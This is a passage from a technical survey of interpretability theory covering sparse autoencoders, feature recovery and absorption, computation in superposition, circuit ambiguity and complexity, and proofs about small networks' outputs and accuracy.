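Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations to find the feature directions that the decoders in the previous section need. Some theorems show that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still miss the features, while others guarantee that it finds the most common ones. The conclusions differ mainly because the theorems rest on different assumptions about sparsity.

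### What an SAE minimises

An SAE has one hidden layer of $m$ units, known as latents, usually many more than the $d$ dimensions of the activation $h$. An encoder computes the latents $u$, and a decoder adds up one direction for each latent that fires:

$$u = \sigma(Eh + c), \qquad \hat h = Bu + c'.$$

The columns of $B$ are the learned directions, which should match the true directions $a_i$. The classic training objective is

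$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert u\rVert_1\right],$$

where the second term penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

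Low reconstruction error alone does not constrain the directions an SAE learns. Suppose the SAE has two latents for each coordinate, one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j)$ and one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_j)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_j) = h_j$, these $2d$ latents reconstruct every possible activation exactly, whatever the features are. The same construction works after any rotation of the axes. But about $d$ latents fire on every input, instead of $k$, so only the pressure towards sparsity can favour the true features over this solution.

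### Exact reconstruction with the wrong features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They derive a closed-form solution for features that share dimensions as opposite pairs, triangles or other polygons. The solution is to encode with the true directions, $E = A^\top$. Even so, the latents can have the wrong values. One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions:

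$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (0.5,\ 1.0,\ 0.8).$$

The latents $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ rebuild the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$ exactly, but the second and third values are each too low by 0.8. As a result, the second feature looks weaker than the first, although it is the strongest. Cui and colleagues call this "feature shrinking". The true values and the latents produce the same activation, so no decoder could tell them apart, and the error is not really the SAE's fault.

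Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has two active features. They also assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $2d$ such directions, so with 10,000 dimensions the theorem covers at most 20,000 features.

Their uniqueness theorem also requires exactly as many latents as features. Suppose three features lie 120° apart in a plane and the SAE has four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. It rebuilds every activation exactly, yet at most one latent can point along a feature. (This is also a counterexample to the closed-form theorem as stated, which allows spare latents. The true directions leave some error when several of the three features are active, and the four latents leave none.)

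As a remedy, they weight the reconstruction error of each activation coordinate, giving less weight to coordinates that more features share. They report that this made the latents easier to interpret. Reweighting cannot help in the example above, where the error in every coordinate is already zero.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the negative results to separate encoders and decoders and to relatives of the SAE, such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. They approximate the loss by considering only inputs with a single active feature:

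$$\sum_i \omega_i\lVert a_i - B\,\sigma(Ea_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\omega_i$ depends on how often and how strongly feature $i$ occurs alone. Their error bound for this approximation is small only if the average number of active features is far below one.

The approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE rebuilds every $a_i$. With more latents than features, some of the many ways to do this have no latent that matches any feature, but they use several latents to rebuild one feature. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, zero loss requires every $a_i$ to be a multiple of some decoder direction, so the decoder must contain all the features.

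Simulations also suggest that a strict limit on the number of latents helps. Tang and colleagues, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. The table gives the share of these features for which some learned direction had a cosine similarity with the true direction above 0.95 (Tang and colleagues) or 0.8 (Korznikov and colleagues).

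| Simulated data | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, about 10 active | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Korznikov and colleagues: 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, 20 active | Almost none | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| The same with very unequal frequencies | 7–9% | 7–9% | 43% |

In the second row, TopK succeeded, so the data contain enough information to find the directions, and the other SAEs failed because of their design or training. In the last row, every SAE explained about 71% of the variance but mainly found the most common features. Someone who looked only at reconstruction would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

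Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%, a modest gain given that the method needs this prior knowledge.

### Training can get stuck

Even when the best solution has the right features, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE that allows only one active latent per input. The first latent's activation is the sum of the two coordinates, and its decoder direction is $(\frac12,\frac12)$. It fires for both features and leaves a squared error of $\frac12$ on each. The second latent never fires, so it receives no gradient and cannot learn either feature.

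No other decoder does better with this encoder. If the decoder is held fixed, changing the encoder doesn't help as long as the first latent keeps responding to both features. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They prove that whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent gets at least two, a partial minimum with that division exists. The theorem doesn't cover how often training ends at a partial minimum.

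A common fix is to reset latents that never fire so that they point towards badly reconstructed inputs. Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the final loss was lower than without resets. This result fits their explanation, but a lower loss is only indirect evidence of better features.

### How a child feature absorbs its parent

In feature absorption, a latent that seems to represent a general concept fails to fire on some specific cases, because a more specific latent has taken them over. Suppose "dog" and "Border Collie" have perpendicular unit directions $a_p$ and $a_c$. Every collie is a dog, so a collie gives the activation $a_p + a_c$ and any other dog gives $a_p$. If one dog in ten is a collie, two dictionaries compare as follows:

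| | True features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | $a_p$ and $a_c$ | $a_p$ and $(a_p+a_c)/\sqrt2$ |
| Latents for another dog | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Latents for a collie | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, \sqrt2)$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Average sum of latent values | 1.1 | 1.04 |

A ReLU encoder can compute the second dictionary's latents. The first is $(a_p - a_c)\cdot h$, which is 0 for collies and 1 for other dogs, and the second is $\sqrt2\,a_c\cdot h$. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the choice between them depends on sparsity, which favours the wrong one. The "dog" latent has exactly the right direction, but a dog detector based on it would miss every collie.

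Tang and colleagues prove that if one latent can respond to all the children of a parent concept, an encoder can also give some child its own latent while the first latent responds only to the others. This shows that absorption is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would favor it, because their loss has no sparsity penalty and their approximation leaves out inputs where parent and child are both active.

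In the example, "dog" and "Border Collie" always have the same strength on a collie. If the two strengths varied independently, no single direction could fit every collie, and an SAE allowed two latents per input would fit collies better by using two.

### A training method with a guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a modified SAE finds all the features. They begin by showing that the data determine the directions if:

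- each input has at most a fixed number of active features, none with a negative value;
- the average value of a feature, when active, is not close to zero;
- the directions are nearly orthogonal;
- of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt M$.

The last condition makes it possible to tell each feature apart from the features that occur with it. For example, if the other features in texts about tennis vary from text to text, the average activation over those texts points almost exactly along the tennis direction. Any other decomposition that meets the conditions then has nearly the same directions, except that it may split one feature into several.

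But this condition is very strict when $M$ is large. With a million features, $1/\sqrt M$ is 0.1%, so the condition holds only if far fewer than one in a thousand texts about tennis mention Wimbledon. Parent and child features, such as "dog" and "collie", violate it completely, since every collie is a dog.

The training method gives all latents the same negative bias, so that each fires on only a small share of inputs. At each step, a latent's weight vector moves towards the inputs on which the latent fires and is then rescaled to unit length. A latent that starts slightly closer to one feature fires more often when that feature is present, so its weight vector moves further towards that feature. With enough latents, at least one moves towards each feature.

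The proof assumes Gaussian feature directions, a smooth version of ReLU and an output scale so small that the latents do not affect one another. The SAE therefore reconstructs almost nothing during training, and the proof doesn't rely on low reconstruction error. In simulations with 256 features, 48 dimensions and three active features, recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

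Chen and colleagues also developed a practical version that adjusts the biases during training and gives different groups of latents different target firing rates. They tested it on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the theorem covers only the simplified method.

### Why the most common features should survive

Peng and colleagues ask what any good sparse decomposition must look like, however one finds it. They assume that activations have the form $Az$ with at most $k$ active features, all with positive values, and that $A$ has a restricted isometry property. For some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries,

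$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert.$$

Two different lists of $k$ active features differ in at most $2k$ entries, so they can't produce the same activation. This rules out the ambiguity in Cui and colleagues' example, but it also rules out pairs of opposite directions, which trained toy models often learn.

Their uniqueness theorem also requires every set of $k$ features to occur together, with values varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting activations. Some of those combinations may be impossible in language.

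Under these assumptions, an exact decomposition whose directions satisfy the same isometry condition cannot use fewer than $k$ features per input. If it has fewer directions than the original, it must use at least $2k$ features on some input. If it has the same number of directions and the same $k$, it is the original decomposition in a different order.

Peng and colleagues explain this by analogy with a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a pavement could save a word by inventing one for the combination. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one for the combination and one for "without the pavement".

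A real SAE probably has fewer latents than there are features, and it reconstructs only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, with the features numbered from most to least common, and let

$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

be the total probability of the features beyond the $m$-th. If an SAE with $m$ latents reconstructs nearly as well as possible, it recovers every feature with $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$.

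An SAE can always represent the $m$ most common features and ignore the rest, with an error of order $T(m)$. Missing feature $i$ adds an error of order $p_i$. If $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$, an SAE that misses the feature cannot be close to the best possible error. The hard part of the proof is to show that an SAE cannot avoid this error by representing the feature with different mixtures of dictionary elements on different inputs.

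The theorem requires that every input has exactly $k$ active features, that the SAE uses the same $k$, that feature values are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that no feature always accompanies another. It also assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Training does not guarantee this, as the examples of partial minima show.

The guarantee is weak. If the $i$-th most common feature has a probability proportional to $1/i^2$, an SAE with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ features. Ignoring constants, that is 64 features for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. SAEs recovered far more in the researchers' simulations.

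A further theorem covers parents with two children each. It guarantees that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as each parent and each child, but not that the directions match. They need not match, because

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

holds for every $\lambda \ge 0$ and both sides have the same features active. The theorem requires the strengths of parent and child to vary enough, so it does not contradict the example with collies.

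The result also suggests that absorption may go away as SAEs grow. For example, a "pet" feature might have the children "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent available for these features learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, and no single latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features separately, if enough latents can be active on each input.

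### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

If larger SAEs recover more and more of the same features, directions from small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones. Among directions from SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron reappeared at all five larger sizes. More common features were more likely to reappear.

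SAEs trained on different datasets should also find the features common to both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of datasets, including a pair in which only one dataset drew on Wikipedia. With principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore do not lead every method to find the same directions.

The predicted disappearance and return of parent features also occurred in some cases. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of texts with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for the letter "a" fired on all the "ah" texts but on only 24% to 39% of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of each group. This dip in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the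 smaller SAEs use more latents per input, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active latents.

These results support the theory because it predicted patterns that many researchers did not expect. But structures other than sums of sparse features could also produce stable directions. For example, if texts fall into clear clusters, different SAEs may find the same clusters even if nothing more basic underlies them. Training the same SAEs on embeddings from an untrained model would show how much of the stability comes from the texts themselves.

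The matching threshold is also loose. A cosine of 0.7 is far above what random directions would give in 3,072 dimensions, but it allows an angle of about 45°, so a match doesn't show that two SAEs found the same direction. Even with this threshold, 41% to 74% of directions had no match across datasets. The unmatched directions might represent rarer features, as the theory allows, or they might not represent true features at all.

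### Different seeds and random directions

Chen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both cite evidence that SAEs can also differ when only the random seed changes. If two SAEs of the same size learn different directions, they cannot both have found all the features. The recovery principle guarantees only that common features are recovered, so it allows SAEs to disagree on rare ones.

Instability varies with the training method. Chen and colleagues compared their method with TopK on the same language model, at a similar reconstruction loss, and found that a smaller share of the TopK latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in runs with other seeds. TopK recovered features best in the simulations above, so success on synthetic data does not ensure stability on real activations.

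Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual SAE scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, but held parts of each SAE at or near random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs that use 160 latents per input on average.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of latent descriptions | Probe on one latent | Causal editing |
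|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random and fixed | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The description score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict when the latent fires. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the probing and editing scores it cites come from different baselines. In the paper's 30 main comparisons, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

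The baseline that keeps directions near their random start is also only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature almost certainly lies outside the range that any latent can reach, but this rules out only an exact match. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, the probing score was 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

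The experiments show that an SAE can get decent scores for description, probing and editing without the right decoder directions, so such scores don't prove that it has found them. The experiments don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire even when the decoder is completely fixed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

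### Recovered features that never fire

A latent can fail as a detector even when its decoder direction almost perfectly matches a feature's direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the closest decoder direction, activated the feature alone, and set the matching latent to zero to see whether the output changed.

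In a good SAE, every one of the 22 features matched a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But for two features, with similarities above 0.999, the matching latent never fired when the feature was active, so deleting the latent had no effect in those cases. Each of these two features points almost exactly opposite to another feature. The SAE had only one latent for each opposite pair, and that latent fired only for the other feature.

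The matches look perfect only because the comparison ignores the sign of the cosine. The true cosine is close to −1, so a signed comparison would have ruled them out. Taking only the closest match could also miss another latent that points in the right direction and does fire.

Bal says in the abstract that up to 77% of features that pass the usual test in a deliberately poor SAE are causally inert. That figure is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, and Bal reports a cosine above 0.9 for only one of the 17. When Bal repeated the experiment with a deterministic procedure, 18 features passed the test, but three of them were matched to latents that never fired.

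These latents do have some causal effect. In all five cases with opposite features across the two SAEs, forcing the latent to a negative value strongly increased the missing feature in the output. The latent can therefore be used to steer that feature, even though it is useless for detecting it.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts, each with eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and for one of these the matching latent never fired on the positive prompts. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens, but checking for it takes only one pass of the encoder over examples that contain the feature.

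## Can the computation itself be recovered or certified?

An analyst who knows which features a layer holds still has to find the circuit that turns them into new features in the next layer. Even tiny networks can have thousands of circuits that fit equally well, and finding the smallest one is intractable in the worst case. A weaker goal is to guarantee what the network outputs without running it on every input. Such guarantees exist only for networks with random weights and very small trained ones.

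### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a network that receives $M$ on/off features, at most two of which are on at once, and must compute the ANDs of $N$ chosen pairs. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

The outputs can be stored in few dimensions because two active inputs form a single pair, so at most one output is on at a time. By the earlier argument on random directions, about 220 dimensions can hold a million such outputs and let a linear decoder read each one to within 0.5. A billion outputs need about 330.

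Computing them takes more, and the proof is a counting argument:

1. Fix the architecture, so that only the weights decide which ANDs the network computes. The same $N$ pairs can appear at the output in $N!$ different orders, so there are at least $N!$ different functions.
2. Each function needs its own setting of the weights. Since $B$ bits have $2^B$ settings, $B$ must be at least $\log_2 N!$, which is about $N\log_2(N/e)$.
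3. A fixed number of $d\times d$ layers with fixed precision holds a number of bits proportional to $d^2$. The width must therefore be at least of order $\sqrt{N\log N}$.

With three layers of 8-bit weights, the width has to be at least 880 for a million ANDs and 34,400 for a billion.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every such list, so it doesn't limit any single function. Most of the bits specify the order of the outputs. With 2,000 inputs, choosing a million of the two million possible pairs takes about 2 million bits, and specifying their order takes 18.5 million. Without a required order, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound.

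A similar bound holds if the network may make mistakes on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. The proof uses only functions that differ from each other on more than twice that share of inputs, so no single setting of the weights can compute two of them within the allowed error. Shi and colleagues point out that the share counts only inputs that switch on one of the listed pairs. A network that always output zero would be correct on most other inputs.

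Adler and Shavit also construct a network whose width, of order $\sqrt N\log N$, nearly meets the bound. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one pair, every AND gate gets its own small random set of neurons. These neurons add the pair's two inputs, subtract 1 and apply ReLU, so the pair activates them only when both inputs are on. Because the sets overlap, this also causes weak activity in other gates' sets, but averaging over each set shrinks it and a threshold removes it. The outputs are then exact, so errors don't build up when such networks are stacked. The construction assumes two active inputs. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order $k2^k\log M$, and $k2^k$ exceeds 10,000 when $k = 10$.

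Hänni and colleagues solve a different problem, in which one layer must make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. Random Gaussian weights can do this, as described in the section on probes, but the paper's construction makes it easier to see how the ANDs share neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are on. "A and B" can then be read by averaging the neurons that connect to both A and B.

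Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to 5% of the inputs. A and B then share about 25 neurons. If both are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If A and a third feature C are on instead, only the shared neurons that also connect to C are active, so the average is typically about 0.05.

For fixed $k$ and error $\varepsilon$, the required width grows only as a power of $\log M$, or roughly as $\sqrt M$ if the inputs are in superposition. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the layer computes one fixed function and the counting argument applies only to a large set of functions. But a power of $\log M$ can still be large. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 M$ is about 25 billion for a million features. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all other constants set to 1, the bound is 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as a layer with a separate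 neuron for each AND.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. If each AND doubles the error in its inputs, ten layers multiply it by about a thousand. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network with width of order $M^{2/3}k^2$, up to logarithms, can then imitate a deep circuit with $M$ gates per layer on almost all sparse inputs. They cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, in which small changes to the activations barely changed the output, as weak evidence that real networks correct errors.

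Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found their routing mechanism in small trained networks. On the all-pairs task, however, *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits rather than the sparse connections of the designed layer.

### Does training find such solutions?

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, few of them nonzero at once. A network that used one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignored the other 50 would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

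Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network stores the inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output. Since the directions are not quite orthogonal, the inputs arrive slightly mixed, and the neurons have to correct for this. What they actually learn is

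$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is here a small mixing matrix, not the number of features.

With $M = 0$, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, it immediately lost its advantage. The advantage grew with the size of the entries of $M$, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is roughly how much random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap.

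The more complicated target probably gives a lower error because shared neurons leak part of one feature into another's output. These leaks are all errors on the clean task, but mixing makes some of them part of the target. This would explain why the entries of $M$ correlate strongly with those of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, the linear map through the neurons. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism, and a hand-built solution based on $M$ alone beat the simple one but not the trained network.

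Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, as it did with every other exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8.

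Sharing neurons causes many small errors, while ignoring a feature causes a few large ones. Twelve errors of 0.3 have a sum of squares of 1.08, slightly worse than a single error of 1. With fourth powers, the twelve errors sum to 0.10 and the single error is still 1, so sharing is much better under the higher exponent.

The mechanism resembles the designed layer of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations from one feature on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the second feature's, which shows that the choice of neurons identifies the feature.

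A simplified version of the trained weights has only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and the scale of the decoder. With these weights, the loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the solution that ignores half the features had 28 times the loss. Randomly generated sets with small overlaps did about as well as the trained ones, so it hardly matters which neurons a feature gets.

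This is good evidence that training can produce computation with shared neurons. But the factor of 28 applies to the fourth-power loss, which penalises ignored features heavily. Sharing also makes the network underestimate its active outputs, by about a fifth according to Shi and colleagues. Sharing depends on more than the loss, too. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which a network learned absolute values with shared neurons and used a ReLU at the output to remove some of the interference.

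### One network, many circuits

If a network is small enough, one can test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network that computes the XOR of two bits using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

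They then looked for every way to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For instance, a neuron that adds the two input bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the threshold for counting an output as true is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Some choices make the later neurons impossible to interpret, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

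Starting from an algorithm did not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues took two logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could stand for the formulas' intermediate steps. A set of neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activations with values from another input changed the output exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

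Larger networks had more possible circuit interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

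The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because a circuit with one superfluous neuron added counts as a new circuit, and a network may really compute XOR in two places at once. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they come from interventions on the whole network and two different algorithms passed. A perfect score on such a test therefore doesn't show that an analyst has found *the* algorithm.

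In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, breaking ties by choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation. They also argue that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

Testing every circuit soon becomes impossible, since there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a better search method could avoid testing them all. One problem they study is finding at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the network's output on a given input without the rest of the network.

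Many versions of the circuit-finding problem are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and many versions are hard even to approximate. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* argues that such results count against the hope of some cognitive science researchers that full access to every neuron would be a shortcut to understanding.

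Some versions can be harder still, such as finding a circuit that agrees with the network on all inputs. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires showing that no input makes the circuit and the network disagree.

These results all concern worst-case networks. A typical proof of NP-hardness encodes a known hard problem in a network's weights, and training may never produce such weights. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that little is known about which circuit problems are easy in practice. They also suggest that it captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty, citing experiments in which circuit-finding methods gave conflicting or unfaithful results. The theorems do not imply that lower bound, because they would still be true if the problems were easy for every trained network. The methods may also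 have failed for other reasons, such as poor search or the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

Searches for circuits that meet a weaker standard are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks that behaviour. For a single input, one can find such a circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one. The circuit may still include many unnecessary neurons, but the search takes at most one run of the network per neuron.

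### Predicting a random network's average output

One can sometimes predict a network's behaviour from its weights without finding a circuit. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center do this for random MLPs, which are fully connected networks with random weights. They use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

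With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, there is an exact formula. The input to neuron $i$ is $w_i\cdot x$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\lVert w_i\rVert$, so the neuron's average activation is $\lVert w_i\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$. If $v_i$ is its readout weight, the network's average output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_i v_i\lVert w_i\rVert.$$

In deeper networks, the inputs to later neurons are no longer exactly Gaussian. Cumulant propagation keeps track of how far they depart from it. The first cumulants of a set of activations are their means and the second are their covariances. The higher ones are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The method works as follows:

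1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which has mean zero and the identity as its covariance.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, update the cumulants exactly. A mean $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, for example, and a covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function with polynomials and calculate the new cumulants from the old ones, keeping only those up to some order $K$.
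4. After the last layer, the first cumulant is the estimated average output.

This works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many nearly independent terms, so its input is close to Gaussian. The covariance between two different neurons is also only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the terms the method drops become small as the width $d$ grows. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need more careful treatment. When Wu and colleagues left out that treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

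Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, each costing order $d^2$ operations, to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only order $d/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total, a gain of a factor of the width. The theorem assumes:

- independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs;
- polynomial activation functions;
- a fixed number of layers as the width grows;
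- a target error $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/d^2$ or smaller, but no smaller than some fixed power of $1/d$.

The error is an average over random draws of the weights, so the theorem does not certify the estimate for any single network.

The experiments used ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The gain in running time is smaller, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the time in the current code.

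The advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether a value exceeds 3 and estimated how often that happens. For events with a probability of about two in a million, their estimates typically had an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would almost always have included no such event, giving an estimated probability of zero.

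Trained weights remain an open problem because they are not independent. As the section on training showed, a single gradient step can add the same direction to every neuron in a layer. The covariances between those neurons no longer shrink with width, so the terms the method drops may be large. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require a record of training. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for text or photographs.

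The estimates were also used to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse as the weights stop being random.

### Proving a trained model's accuracy

Researchers have proved guarantees about some tiny trained models by using explanations of how the models work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence.

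The simplest way to prove that a model finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose its attention picks out the largest number and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. One can then calculate how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and how reliably the model copies each number. If attention favours the largest number strongly enough to outweigh anything the others could contribute, the answer must be correct, and the same calculation proves this for many sequences at once.

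Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a model, using 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. We can therefore test an explanation by the length of the proof it leads to and the accuracy that proof guarantees. The test doesn't require a unique explanation, since two different accounts of the same network can both lead to valid proofs.

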